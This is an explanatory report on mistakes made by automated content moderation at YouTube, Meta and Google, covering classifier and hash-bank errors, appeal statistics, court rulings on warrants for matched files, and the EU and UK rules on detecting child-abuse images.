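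The number of videos YouTube wrongly removed that spring is unknown because creators did not contest 97% of the removals. Reviewers ordinarily cleared millions of flagged videos each quarter, which is some reason to suspect that the number was well above 161,000. A random audit of removed videos could have estimated it. YouTube instead publishes an audit called the Violative View Rate, which samples videos that people have watched and estimates the share of views that went to videos that break the rules. In the second quarter of 2025, the rate was 0.14% to 0.15%. It reflects what the system misses but cannot detect excessive removal, since a service that deleted every video would score zero. Google also warns that it could not review all the audit's samples in the last two weeks of March and the first two weeks of April 2020.

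YouTube relies on software at least as heavily today. Google's *Transparency Center* lists more than 20.7 million removals in the second half of 2025. In the third quarter, automated systems flagged about 11.89 million of the 12.14 million videos that YouTube removed, or 98%, according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*.

The overturn rate fell from 25% in early 2020 to 15% in the later quarter in the table, but the reversal share rose slightly, from 0.67% to 0.76%, because creators appealed nearly twice as large a share of removals. In another quarter for which Google has published figures, creators appealed 369,398 of 9,116,182 removals and YouTube reinstated 46,372 videos, an overturn rate of 13% and a reversal share of 0.5%. More accurate classifiers could explain the lower overturn rates, but so could stricter reviewers or more appeals from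 people who had broken the rules.

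## Two Meta removals: a nudity classifier and a bank of matched images

YouTube's totals show how many removals the company reversed, but not why the mistakes happened. For Facebook and Instagram, the Oversight Board has published accounts of individual mistakes. Meta, which owns both services, created the Board so that users whose appeals the company had rejected could take their case to outsiders. Five members prepare each decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it.

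Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must obey a ruling on whether a post stays up, and must consider whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, this applies to full decisions, short ones issued after Meta has changed its mind, and urgent ones. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, software and procedures. Meta must reply but may refuse. The Board first ruled on account bans in June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

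In both cases below, Meta admitted its mistake and restored the post after the Board selected the case, so the binding part of each ruling changed nothing for the user. The recommendations mattered more, but Meta was free to decline them.

### A classifier removes a breast cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with a Portuguese title about recognising the signs of breast cancer. It contained eight captioned photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. According to the Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to find nudity in photos detected and removed the post without human involvement. Meta, then called Facebook, banned most pictures of female nipples but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness.

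The notice quoted Instagram's Community Guidelines, which banned nudity with a few exceptions, such as breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. The exception for breast cancer awareness appeared only in Facebook's longer Community Standards. Those standards also governed Instagram, but Meta had not told Instagram users which set of rules took precedence. The notice therefore cited a rule that the post appeared to break. In its response to the ruling, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta admitted that the same notice on Facebook would have mentioned the health exception. Meta also did not tell users when software had made a decision, and both omissions gave users less reason to appeal.

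This user appealed, without success. Nobody outside Meta knows whether a person looked at the appeal. Meta had said that the pandemic had reduced its review capacity and that not every appeal would get human review. It told the Board that the method was irrelevant and only the outcome mattered.

Meta discovered the error only when the Board selected the case, and it restored the post in early December. It then asked the Board to drop the case because Meta and the user no longer disagreed. The Board refused, partly because the post had been down during the October awareness campaign it was made for. The Board also objected that Meta could avoid any review by correcting the mistakes the Board pointed out.

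The Board blamed the classifier's error on a failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta replied that its model does take text in images into account, but cannot let through everything that mentions breast cancer, because some people add those words to prohibited images to evade detection. It said the main difficulty was that the model had few examples to learn from, because breast cancer posts are rare compared with nudity that breaks the rules. Meta published no test results to support this, but it is consistent with how classifiers learn. Even a model that is accurate overall is likely to make errors on rare exceptions to a common violation.

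### What the Board asked for after the Brazilian case

The Board accepted that Meta needs software to find prohibited images. It also accepted that software may have to immediately remove child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent, provided that Meta audits those removals and lets users appeal to a person. It considered automated removal of ordinary adult nudity without such safeguards disproportionate.

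| Recommendation | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Improve detection of text within images | Deployed a change in July 2021 |
| State the breast cancer exception in Instagram's rules | Added it |
| Tell users when software made the decision | Agreed in 2021 to test the effect of doing so |
| Let users appeal nudity removals to a person | Declined |
| Continually audit a representative sample of automated removals | Did not address this in its 2021 response |
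| Publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share reversed after human review | Planned in late 2024 to give the Board some accuracy data in confidence |

Only the text-detection change has a published effect. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, it helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed, over 30 days in February and March 2023. This avoids the evasion problem because the words "breast cancer" don't prove that a post is allowed, but are a good reason to have someone check it before removal.

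Meta does not report how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers left up, or how many similar posts the software still removed. The period also excludes October, when awareness campaigns are busiest. Mistakes did continue. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) overturned another removal, and Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more posts that the company had removed under its nudity rule, including pictures of mastectomy scars and personal accounts of treatment. These cases do not establish how often such mistakes occurred.

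The 2023 figure may also be out of date. In January 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan said that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company said it would focus its automated scanning on serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

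### Appeals that software decides

Meta's refusal to guarantee human review of nudity appeals is harder to assess, because Meta said in 2021 that content reviewers already handled most appeals. It defended keeping the option of automated review by saying that it typically launches automated removals only when they are at least as accurate as its reviewers.

Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's mistakes on breast cancer posts. Suppose 100,000 removals include 100 such posts. If the classifier is wrong about all 100 and 1,900 others, it is 98% accurate. Reviewers who were wrong about 3,000 removals would be 97% accurate but might recognise 90 of the breast cancer posts, so the users who posted those 100 would be much better off appealing to the reviewers.

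The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from September 2024, describes a case in which no person reviewed either the removal or the appeal. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza under several rules, including those on graphic violence and hate speech. Its software removed footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times because of a classifier score. A platform that lowers its thresholds knowingly accepts more false positives, and an appeal decided by a classifier score gives users little protection from them, so human review of appeals matters more at such times.

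Human reviewers also need information that the software lacked. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users explain in an appeal why they had posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and about eight in ten users who appealed gave an explanation. Of those, one in five said they were raising awareness and one in three said they were joking. The paper does not report how many of these appeals succeeded, and some people will say they were joking when they were not. In 2021 the Board also asked Meta to prioritize human review of appeals that rely on an exception in the rules, as the Brazilian user's could have done. Meta's report on the second half of 2025 still listed this as "assessing feasibility".

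### Looking for rare mistakes

Publishing audit results and reversals for each rule would let outsiders compare the accuracy of, for example, nudity and hate speech removals. But even a sound audit could miss the problem in the Brazilian case. If one nudity removal in 10,000 is a breast cancer post, about nine in ten random samples of 1,000 removals will contain none. Meta would have to draw a separate sample from removals that mention cancer, surgery or breastfeeding, and weight the results as in any stratified audit.

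The Board noted in *Breast Self Exam* that Meta says it already does the work described in one of the earlier recommendations for reducing these errors, but has published nothing to demonstrate it. Meta took almost four years to move the recommendation on publishing reversals from "assessing feasibility" to "implementing in part". It did so in its report on the second half of 2024, where it also promised a confidential overview of enforcement accuracy. Its report on the second half of 2025 no longer lists the recommendation.

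Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* states that the company has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of, 81% of the Board's 309 recommendations. But exploring feasibility can end in refusal, as it did with human review of nudity appeals.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia replied to a post with a cartoon of the national police crest. It showed three officers kicking and beating a bleeding figure, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the comment in January 2022, when it had three views and nobody had reported it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the removal to a human reviewer who had mistakenly put the image in a matching bank for criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to scan existing posts as well as new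 uploads, so software can remove old comments.

When the user appealed, Meta kept the comment down but cited a different rule, which bans inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The user told the Board that they were confused about why Meta had removed a picture that reflected reality in Colombia.

Altogether, 215 users appealed removals of the same cartoon, and 210 of them (98%) succeeded, yet the picture remained in the bank. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties only after that.

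The Board hears users only after Meta has rejected their appeals, so the case reached it through one of the five appeals that reviewers wrongly rejected. If the reviewers had judged all 215 appeals correctly, no user could have taken the cartoon to the Board, and it might have stayed in the bank much longer.

Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but forbade it to publish the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The public therefore cannot calculate what share of the removals users appealed. If a classifier had made the removals, its error rate would be almost entirely unknown. The missing figure matters less here because every removal involved the same picture, and 210 successful appeals are strong evidence that the picture did not belong in the bank. The evidence would be weaker for an image whose meaning depends on who posts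 it. Journalists who posted terrorist propaganda, for example, might appeal and win while the group's supporters did not appeal, and the image could still belong in the bank.

Meta said that two reviewers must agree before it adds an image to a bank under its rule on dangerous organisations. The Board does not explain how the cartoon passed this check. A second reviewer can catch a mistake only by not making the same one, and both reviewers may have misread a crest with batons and blood in the same way.

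### Letting successful appeals correct the bank

The Board recommended that a bank entry get a new human review when many of the removals it causes are appealed and many of those appeals succeed. It also asked Meta to set a deadline for removing entries found to be harmless. Successful appeals would then correct the source of the error as well as restore individual posts.

Such a trigger can act quickly with few false alarms. Suppose a service reviews an entry if at least four of its first five appeals succeed. If reviewers mistakenly grant 5% of appeals against correct entries, and their mistakes are independent, only about one correct entry in 33,000 will trigger a review. A wrong entry whose appeals succeed as often as the cartoon's did has a more than 99% chance of triggering a review, so the cartoon would almost certainly have come up for review after five appeals, long before the 215th.

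In practice the reviewers may not be independent, because Meta's banks can also provide guidance to people reviewing banked content, which could encourage them to repeat the original mistake. If reviewers deferred as Rottier and colleagues found police specialists did, fewer appeals would succeed, and the trigger depends on successful appeals. Reviewers should therefore judge the appeal without seeing the decision recorded in the bank.

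Correcting a bank entry also helps users who never appealed. Restoring the Brazilian post did not protect later posts from the nudity classifier, so Meta needed people to check uncertain posts before removal and to hear appeals afterwards.

The trigger depends on people appealing. A wrong entry that matches only a few old comments may never reach five appeals, so a service that wants to find it will have to recheck the bank itself, as NCMEC did with its list of child abuse hashes.

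### What Meta changed in its banks

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" much like the Board's proposal. It pauses enforcement on a group of matched images when a small number of appeals have succeeded and the ratio of successes to failures is high enough. Staff can then review the images and move harmless ones to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies from removal. For some established banks, staff remove entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta planned to extend these measures gradually because different teams run different banks. It did not publish the appeal rates that trigger a review.

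Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one component would be misleading because a later step may correct an earlier error. The cartoon case weakens that argument. Reviewers corrected the error 210 times at a later step, but the software kept repeating it because nobody corrected the bank entry.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marks the recommendation on deadlines as complete, but only implemented "in part". When an entry produces a large number of matches, Meta now pauses enforcement while someone reviews it. If nobody finishes the review within a target time, the pause becomes permanent. In 2022, by contrast, the software kept removing the cartoon while the alert awaited review. Slow reviews will now leave some prohibited images up instead of taking harmless ones down. Meta gave the Board the full procedure in confidence, and its public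 summary omits the target time and the number of entries that staff have removed.

The Board has asked Meta to build a similar warning system for symbols associated with dangerous organisations, since a banned symbol can also appear in many harmless posts. Meta was still assessing that request at the end of 2025.

The Board proposed that successful appeals trigger a pause, but in the published description of the new procedure the trigger is a large number of matches. An image may match often because it is popular and harmless, or because many people are spreading something that the service is right to block, as with the video of the Christchurch attack. Successful appeals often show which is the case, but the number of matches does not. An image wrongly added to the bank might also never trigger a pause if it matches only a few hundred posts. Since Meta has kept secret how many copies of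 the cartoon it removed, outsiders cannot tell whether the new system would have caught that mistake.

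## Google's child-abuse classifier and two fathers' photographs

In the mistakes described so far, people lost a post or a video. A false positive for child abuse can lead a company to close all of a person's accounts and can start a police investigation. Hill (2022) reported two such cases in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, for The New York Times. The fathers, Mark and Cassio, asked to be identified only by their first names. The police cleared both men, but Google kept their accounts closed.

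### The photographs and the bans

One Friday night in February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs so that a doctor could see them before a video appointment the next morning. Mark took them on his Android phone, and his wife sent several close-ups to the clinic. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared the infection. Mark's phone had backed up the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them.

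Two days after taking the photographs, Mark received a notice that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that seriously broke its rules and could be illegal. The notice linked to several possible reasons, including child sexual abuse and exploitation. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere.

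Mark had once worked on software for removing videos that users had flagged, so he expected a human reviewer to clear things up. He requested a review and explained the infection. A few days later Google refused, without giving a reason.

Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. He learned of this only in December, when the police wrote to him. The investigator had tried to contact him earlier, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent the investigator's report to Google with a second appeal, which also failed.

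Cassio's case began in Houston a day after Mark's. A paediatrician asked for pictures of his son's infection. Cassio's Android phone backed them up, and he sent them to his wife on Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, but, like Mark, he did not get his account back.

### From the flag to the police

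Checking the fathers' photographs against a bank of known abuse images would not have flagged them, except through a rare false match, because they were new. Google built its classifier in 2018 to find new images of abuse, which may show children police could still rescue. It trained the model on illegal material from users' accounts and on harmless pictures. Jasper writes that the system classifies a child playing in a bathtub or backyard as benign. A medical close-up is harder to classify because it can look very similar to an abusive picture. Hill, who saw Mark's photographs, called the decision to flag them understandable.

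A Google moderator checked whether a flagged picture met the federal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If it did, Google locked the account, searched it for more such material and reported the user to the CyberTipline, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline received 29.3 million reports in 2021. Its 40 analysts focused on pictures that might show new victims, and NCMEC counted both boys among more than 4,260 potential new victims that year.

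A report like this can lead other companies' hash-matching systems to repeat a classifier's mistake, because NCMEC adds new abuse images to the hash list it shares with them. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her too. Hill does not report whether NCMEC added the photographs to its list.

### Why the reviewer may repeat the mistake

A reviewer can easily correct a classifier that has mistaken an onion for a body, because the mistake is visible in the picture. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about child pornography crimes, told Hill that medical images are not abusive, because people take them "for nonsexual reasons", but a reviewer who sees only the image has to guess why someone took it.

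Adding more reviewers does little to prevent mistakes caused by information missing from the picture. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 10% of harmless flagged pictures. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm the same picture only 1% of the time. But if both are wrong because the picture lacks information they need, they will make mostly the same mistakes, and the share that both wrongly confirm will stay close to 10%.

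Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted paediatricians to help its reviewers recognise conditions that might appear in medical photographs. The reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. That is weak evidence against his explanation, because he had noticed swelling, and his son's doctor had a consultation to go on as well as the pictures.

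Lilley also said that a later review of Mark's account had found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video and could no longer watch it, but he thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. The digital rights group EFF objected that Google employees had looked through his entire collection of family photographs. The wider search turned up another ambiguous recording but did not explain the first pictures. The police had access to the same account and found no abuse.

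In Cassio's case, a customer service representative said that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rules. Google stood by both decisions.

Google and the police also applied different standards. US law does not require companies to search for abuse images, but it does require them to report any "apparent" violation they find, and a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read "apparent" to include pictures that look illegal but may not be. A reviewer who reports a doubtful picture is therefore complying with the law. Such a low standard makes sense for a report that the police will investigate, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban, which the reporting law does not require.

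### What a suspect can be told

A service has good reasons to tell a suspected abuser very little. Someone who learns of a report could destroy devices, warn other offenders or frighten a child into silence before the police arrive. Details of what the software detected could help people evade it. The service also cannot safely attach the picture to the notice, because doing so might count as distributing illegal material.

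However, closing an account also warns its owner. Google's ban alerted Mark within two days, and the accompanying list of reasons mentioned child abuse. A guilty person would have received the same warning, so leaving the exact reason vague probably did little to protect the investigation. To avoid alerting a suspect, Google would have had to delay the ban, which might have let an abuser keep sharing pictures. In either case, Google could preserve the material already on its servers for the police.

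A service can therefore tell the user which rule it applied, and when and on which product it found the material. It can also say that software flagged the picture, that a person confirmed the flag, and whether staff examined the rest of the account. It can explain what evidence would help an appeal, such as messages from a doctor. It may need to withhold the technical details and, for a time, whether it has contacted the police.

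Any secrecy about an investigation should end when the investigation does. The police told Mark about their investigation once it was over, but nothing required Google to reconsider the ban. When Mark asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, the investigator replied, "You have to talk to Google."

### Changes to Google's appeals

Google replaced its "Request Review" option with "Start Appeal" in November 2022, according to the change log for its policy on disabled accounts. The next month, *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (Hill, 2022) reported that users would be able to give more context when appealing, but that Google would still remove and report anything it judged exploitative.

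Tsai (2023), *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, quotes that article's account of a mother in Colorado who needed weeks to find out why she had lost her account. Her nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She got the account back after four months, once The New York Times had asked Google about it, but Google did not tell her it was working again.

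In 2023, Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, lost her Google accounts after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bottom to YouTube on a dare. According to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, this time Google told her that the reason was child exploitation, so she could explain in her appeal what had happened. Google still refused her repeated appeals for more than a month. Its agents said that the video broke the rules even if a child had posted it without understanding. The company restored her account the day after a reporter inquired, and accepted that the upload was not malicious.

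Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, defended some of this caution in the same article. Paedophiles collect and share innocent family pictures, so even a picture taken innocently can be misused once it circulates. That justifies removing a public video like the one Watkins's son posted, but not cutting off his mother's email.

Under Google's current child-safety policy, the company may disable the user's account, restrict some services or only show an educational warning, depending on the severity of the violation. It may consider surrounding content and other account data when choosing a penalty.

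A user can appeal at most twice. Google promises in its policy that one of its reviewers will consider the second appeal, along with any new information, but does not specify who or what decides the first. It also does not promise that the reviewer will be someone other than the person who confirmed the original flag. The experiments on reviewers' deference, discussed later, suggest that having a different reviewer matters.

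### How many people get their accounts back

Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and even more in the first half of 2022. According to its latest worldwide figures, for a period ending no later than November 2025, Google closed or restricted 360,375 accounts and made 599,046 reports to NCMEC. Its report does not include how many users appealed or how many it reinstated.

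The table gives figures for Google's messaging and email services in the EU. They come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), and the overturn rate is calculated from the report's counts.

| Year | Accounts reported for sending abuse material | Appeals against suspension | Accounts reinstated | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
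| 2023 | 635 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 503 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |

If the reported accounts are roughly the same as the suspended ones, nearly half of the users appealed, compared with 3% to 5% for YouTube's video removals. People have more reason to contest losing an account than losing a video. The overturn rate does not measure how many rejected appeals came from people like Mark.

The Commission also publishes an error rate for Google, which is the share of automatically flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm. It was 1.1% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2024. The rate covers only hash matching, not the classifier. Even if it covered the classifier, it would have counted the fathers' photographs as correct flags, because it includes only the mistakes that reviewers catch, and Google's reviewers confirmed these flags.

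### When no employee has looked at the file

Google sometimes reports hash matches without anyone opening the file, and US courts disagree about whether the police then need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. The courts differ on whether a hash match counts as Google having already viewed the file.

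In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four of Wilson's email attachments because they matched images its employees had classified as child pornography. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's copies. An agent opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email and home. The court ruled the search unlawful and vacated the conviction. It reasoned that the agent had learned more from the images than Google's report contained, and that Wilson still had a privacy interest in his own copies even though a Google employee had seen someone else's.

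In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed that the police needed a warrant, although it said that a hash match might well be enough to get one. It upheld Maher's conviction because the police had reasonably believed that they could open the file without one. The Fourth Circuit also agreed that a warrant was needed in *Lowers* in March 2026. Google employees had opened 31 of 156 matched files, and a detective had opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The court upheld this conviction too, because the evidence behind it emerged months later through a long chain of other events.

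In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart*, joining the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. It reasoned that a computer is less likely to confuse two files than a person comparing them by eye, so an officer who opens a matched file learns nothing important that the company did not already know. The court cited a chance of about 1 in 9 quintillion that two different files would share a hash. That figure applies to exact matching, which the case appears to have involved, but not to perceptual matching. It also does not show whether the employee who first classified the picture was right. In *Lowers*, the government had offered no evidence about the accuracy of either Google's matching or its reviewers.

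Later that month, in *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered Google's video matching, which can flag altered copies of a known video and videos that contain only part of one. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and they did not decide the question. They upheld the conviction because a magistrate judge had told the detective that he did not need a warrant.

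All these cases involved matches to material that a person had once seen. If a company reported a classifier's flag on a new image without checking it, nobody would have seen any copy, and the argument for skipping a warrant would be much weaker. The Eleventh Circuit expressly declined to decide whether a private search must involve a human.

Human review can protect an innocent user by stopping a mistaken report, but if the reviewer confirms the flag, the police can open that picture without a warrant. Because Google's reviewers had looked at the fathers' photographs, a ruling like *Wilson* would not have kept the police from viewing them. It also would not have restored either account, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind Google.

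In October 2026, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Blocker v. United States*, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether users who accept a company's right to review and disclose their files thereby allow the government to search those files without a warrant. The Second and Fourth Circuits have rejected that argument. If the Supreme Court accepted it, the police could open a reported file without a warrant even if no employee had seen it.

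## EU and UK rules on detecting known and new child-abuse images

US law let Google decide whether to search the fathers' photographs for abuse and whether a person should confirm what the software found. From August 2021 to April 2026, an EU regulation also let companies scan private messages for child abuse, but required a person to confirm any new image before the company reported it. The UK plans to have large services look for new images only in content that users share publicly, and would let each service decide what proportion of detections people should check.

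### The EU's temporary permission to scan messages

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on confidential communications, forbids companies from monitoring messages unless the users consent or national law authorises it. In December 2020 its protection expanded from traditional phone services to webmail and messaging apps, which made it unclear whether companies' existing scanning for abuse images was legal. Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception that allowed companies to scan but did not require them to. The exception did not cover audio communications.

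The exception applied to messages between people, not to cloud backups or public posts. If the two fathers had lived in the EU, the exception would have covered the pictures Cassio sent his wife by chat, but not the automatic backups from either man's phone.

Article 3 of the regulation set conditions for companies that relied on the exception. They had to "ensure human oversight of and, where necessary, human intervention in" the scanning. If nobody had previously identified the material as abuse, they could not report it to the police, or to organisations such as NCMEC, "without prior human confirmation". The same rule applied to suspected grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes.

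A company could therefore report a hash match without anyone opening the file, but someone would have to look at a new image flagged by a classifier before the company reported it. This distinction is reasonable when the bank of known images is well checked, because matches against it are more reliable than a classifier's flags for something rare. It is less convincing for loose perceptual matching, where the file may not be the same picture that a person originally reviewed.

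The confirmation rule prevents reports based only on a score. It would not have prevented the reports about Mark and Cassio, because Google's reviewers had confirmed the flags. The regulation did not specify what the reviewer had to know about a picture, or require a second opinion when the picture's meaning depended on why someone took it.

Companies had to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible" and promptly correct the consequences of any that occurred, but the regulation set no maximum error rate. Companies also had to let users complain to them. A company that removed a user's material or blocked their account had to tell them how to complain, and that they could also complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The regulation did not require a different reviewer, or any human reviewer, to decide the complaint.

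### Gaps in the EU error figures

Each company had to publish a yearly report with the number of complaints, their outcomes, and the number and rate of false positives for each technology it used. Outsiders often could not use these reports to compare hash matching with classification, though in principle the required figures would have allowed it. For example, Google's error rates in the European Commission's 2025 report cover hash matching but not the classifier, the tool for which the regulation required human confirmation.

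Any company that followed the confirmation rule would already have had most of the data needed for the missing figure. If staff examine every new image before reporting it, the company can calculate the classifier's precision, as judged by its own reviewers, by dividing the number of images they confirm by the number they examine. The company could publish this result without doing any extra reviews.

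Google's totals for appeals and reinstated accounts also do not separate users flagged by a hash match from those flagged by the classifier. Its 8.8% overturn rate for 2024 could therefore combine a very low rate for known images with a much higher one for new images.

In its first review of the regulation, in December 2023, the Commission found that companies had reported their data in different ways. It concluded that the available information was not enough to show whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion on everyone's messages. When EU lawmakers extended the regulation in 2024, they required companies to use a standard reporting form, which makes the data easier to compare.

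### After the derogation lapsed

The extended derogation lapsed on 3 April 2026. The Commission had proposed a permanent law in 2022, but the EU had not yet adopted one. The ordinary confidentiality rules applied to messages again, so a company needed users' consent or a national law to scan them. Public posts were unaffected because the derogation had never covered them.

In November 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, still listed "EU ePrivacy Derogation Lapse" as a policy topic on the website where it published *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. This suggests, but does not prove, that the EU had not restored the derogation.

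The requirements for human confirmation, redress and error reporting lapsed with the permission to scan messages, because they were conditions of using it. Companies now have less legal scope to scan, but the public no longer gets yearly figures on how often the scanning makes errors. The EU's general rules on notice and appeals remain in force.

### What Ofcom decided in November 2026

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom describes suitable steps in codes of practice. A service that follows a code counts as complying with the duties that code covers, and one that does something else must be able to show that its alternative works. Ministers and journalists often say that services "must" follow the measures, while Ofcom "recommends" them, but in practice the difference is small for a company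 with no equally good alternative.

The codes already included hash matching for known CSAM. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed adding automated detection of new abuse images, grooming, fraud and encouragement of suicide. In its final decisions, published on 16 November 2026 in *Online Safety* (2026), Ofcom kept the detection of new abuse images but postponed most of the rest. It will consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against a broader range of harms.

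Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom explained it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for CSAM images. Fraud, for example, is difficult to detect because an advertisement for an investment may look the same whether or not the company behind it exists, and a classifier that sees only the advertisement cannot distinguish the two cases.

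The UK government put the new measures before Parliament on the day of the decisions. They amend four existing codes and add a new one, whose title ends with "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)" (DCMS, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, 2026). Known and unknown images will therefore have separate codes.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
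|---|---|
| Hash matching for known CSAM on services already covered | In force |
| Hash matching for intimate images shared without consent | In force since 30 September 2026 |
| Hash matching for known CSAM on more services, including pornography sites | Before Parliament |
| Hash matching for terrorist content | Before Parliament |
| Detection of new CSAM images | Before Parliament |
| Bans for users who share CSAM or groom children | Before Parliament |
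| Penalties for users who share other illegal content | Before Parliament |
| Keeping suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds | Before Parliament |
| Age checks where a service limits its anti-grooming protections to children | Before Parliament |
| Automated detection of other harms, such as fraud | Consultation in spring 2027 |

Murray (2026), the online safety minister, writes in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom may issue the measures without a parliamentary vote if neither House objects within a 40-day scrutiny period, and that they take effect 21 days later. Martin expects them to take effect in February 2027.

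### Public posts and private messages

The measure on new images applies only to large platforms and to content that users share publicly. The restriction to public content comes from the Act, which bars Ofcom from using a code to recommend technology that analyses private content. Whether content is public depends on how many people in the UK can reach it, what restricts access, and how easily people can pass it on. A file in a storage account might therefore be private until its owner posts an open link to it. Open Rights Group (2025), a digital rights campaign, noted that the proposals would also affect file storage and sharing services at high risk of hosting abuse images.

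The EU and UK rules are almost opposite in scope. The EU regulation dealt with private messages, which a UK code cannot cover, and left public posts to other laws. Neither covers a parent's backup of medical photographs, although the UK codes do not stop a company from choosing to scan backups, as Google does.

A service cannot read the messages in an encrypted group chat, but Martin reports that Ofcom's revised guidance lets it judge the whole group from its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A mistake could affect every member of the group, including people who never saw the material that made it suspicious.

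Campaigners had asked Ofcom for client-side scanning, in which software checks pictures on the user's phone before the messaging app encrypts them. Ofcom replied that it has no power under the Act to regulate devices. It did not rule out a technology notice, which is an order to one service. Ofcom says such a notice can cover both private and public communications when the target is child abuse, but only public ones when the target is terrorism. The service may comply by using the technology alone or with human moderators.

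A technology notice therefore need not include the human confirmation that the EU required for new images. But the tool must first be accredited against minimum standards of accuracy, a safeguard that the codes lack. Ofcom consulted on possible standards in *Technology Notices* (2024), and the government's standards came into force in September 2026. By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

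### Comparing the two kinds of detection

For known images, the UK government presents the absence of human review as an advantage. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) explains that a platform can remove a matching image "without anyone having to see it first". This spares moderators from viewing abuse and stops copies quickly. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* also notes that hash matching does not require people to review every upload.

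The table compares the measure on intimate images in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) with the June 2025 draft on detecting new material. The wording of the code now before Parliament may differ from the June 2025 draft. Quotations from that draft come from SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article by the technology lawyer Graham Smith.

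| | Hash matching for intimate images | Detecting new material (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a detection | A match with an image on a list | The output of a tool that the service has assessed |
| Main quality check | Maintain the list and manage false positives | Evaluate the tool with "appropriate" performance measures |
| What happens next | The service takes the item down | The service has "reason to suspect" the item and must review it |
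| Human review | An "appropriate proportion" of detections | An "appropriate proportion" of detections |
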